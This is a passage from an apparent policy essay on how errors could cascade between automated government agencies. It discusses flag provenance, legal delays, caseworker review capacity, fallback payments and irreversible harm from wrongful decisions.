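Another safeguard, which would work at any speed, is for the agencies to agree to act on a flag only if the agency that sent it has its own evidence. The tax agency would still act on the original suspensions and flag 2,000 returns. But because those flags would rest entirely on the identity agency's mistake, the benefits agency would ignore them and the error would spread no further. Each flag would need a record of where its evidence came from, and the agencies would miss some real fraud that only their combined suspicions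 would have revealed.

Chiodo and Müller observe that a single participant with an effective shutoff can stop a harmful interaction. This is true here because every trip around the loop passes through all three agencies. If the tax agency also sent its flags directly to the identity agency, a second loop would bypass the benefits agency and any safeguards it had.

### Whether legal delays would slow the loop

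In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. Critics of the fourth premise can use the same theory to reply that public agencies are loosely coupled by design. The law requires notice, hearings and appeals, and judges can suspend a decision while they consider it.

Some of these delays are very long. Caputo gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages. A feedback loop that depended on changing this rule could hardly cause a collapse within hours.

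But an agency can make many individual decisions without changing a rule. The Australian government could send out false debt notices far faster than courts or tribunals could rule on them. The protection people get before an individual decision also varies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before they stopped a person's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards. In the three-agency example, a hearing held afterwards could help the claimant but would come too late to affect the loop.

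Budgets limit payment errors in only one direction. An agency that wrongly pays out too much will eventually run short of money, and somebody will ask why. But if it wrongly stops payments, it spends less than planned, so there is no shortfall to reveal the error, which may even look like a success.

Governments could also remove the delays. The column about the 2028 cascade describes proposals in *The Agentic State*, a report from a group led by Estonia's former chief information officer. Lawmakers would set a broad goal, such as a target for air quality, and AI agents would "continuously translate" it into rules that changed as new data arrived. Such a system might correct a bad limit in a day instead of three years. But if factories also used software to respond to each new limit, the rules and the factories would form a fast feedback loop. Overly strong corrections could make both swing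 back and forth.

Existing law can hinder such plans. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes scrutiny of whether Finnish authorities' automated procedures complied with the law. The most contested were decisions made without direct human involvement. Lawmakers can remove such legal limits, however, and the same report said that Finland would need to amend its laws for automation to proceed.

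For the United States, Caputo proposes that an agency go through a legal process before using any update to an AI system that in effect amends the rule the system applies. This would slow a loop in which agencies keep updating their models in response to one another. It could also slow urgent repairs, so it would need an exception that lets an agency return quickly to an earlier version. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how often models learn from new data and preventing many systems from updating at the same time.

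AI might also speed up correction. Caputo argues that courts, legislators and the public could use it to examine large numbers of official decisions at much lower cost. In the three-agency example, an auditor using AI might find within minutes that thousands of flags came from one update. That would weaken the fourth premise considerably, if someone had the authority to act on the finding immediately and the auditor's model did not make the same mistake as the agencies' models.

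### Staff who could take over

Caseworkers can catch errors that software would pass on, but only as many as they have time to check. Suppose staff at the benefits agency can clear 400 mistaken flags in each cycle. The original 1,000 suspensions produce 1,600 flags, staff clear 400, and the other 1,200 lead to 900 new suspensions. The next cycle produces 780, and the number keeps falling until the error dies out.

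If the agency halves its staff, they clear only 200 flags a trip. The same 1,000 suspensions now lead to 1,050, then 1,110, and the number keeps rising, even though the software and the original error haven't changed. With the larger team, the loop dies out if it starts with fewer than 1,500 suspensions, but with the smaller team the limit is 750. An agency could therefore cut its staff, see no harm from small errors for years, and discover the effect of the cut only when a large error occurred.

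Staff numbers also matter less as the loop speeds up, because a team that can clear 400 flags in three days will clear almost none in a minute.

This is the best reason to take the official's remark about the Department of Agriculture seriously, although the remark was about human review in general, not this kind of failure. Employees who remain may also lose the skill to decide cases themselves if they rarely have to. Even skilled staff can do only a small part of a fast system's work. When the UK's flight-planning software failed in 2023, staff working by hand processed less than a tenth of the usual number of flight plans.

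When a benefits agency's software fails, the agency can keep paying people whatever it paid them last time instead of deciding every case again. Suppose it pays a million people $500 every two weeks, and 1 per cent of them would normally lose their entitlement in that period. Continuing all payments would cost an extra $5 million, while stopping them all would withhold $495 million that people are owed. US states did something similar on a larger scale when they kept people enrolled in Medicaid throughout the pandemic. New applicants would still have to wait, and the agency would need a payment system that worked without the faulty software.

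### Harm that cannot be cancelled

An exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, but a government often cannot fully reverse a mistaken decision. Paying a family the money it wrongly withheld doesn't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime, and releasing someone whom software wrongly kept in detention doesn't restore the days they lost.

These examples support the claim that some of the damage would be permanent. They are not evidence that a sudden collapse is more likely, because harm can be permanent whether or not it spreads.

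The risk of permanent harm affects how engineers should design an emergency stop. Chiodo and Müller recommend automatic shutoffs that trigger when a system suddenly starts acting much faster or having much larger effects. Stopping a trading system usually leaves its owner with the shares already held. Stopping a benefits system could leave people without food unless earlier payments continue by default. In detention, continuing earlier decisions by default would keep people locked up who should have been released, so an agency would need staff ready to review those cases first.
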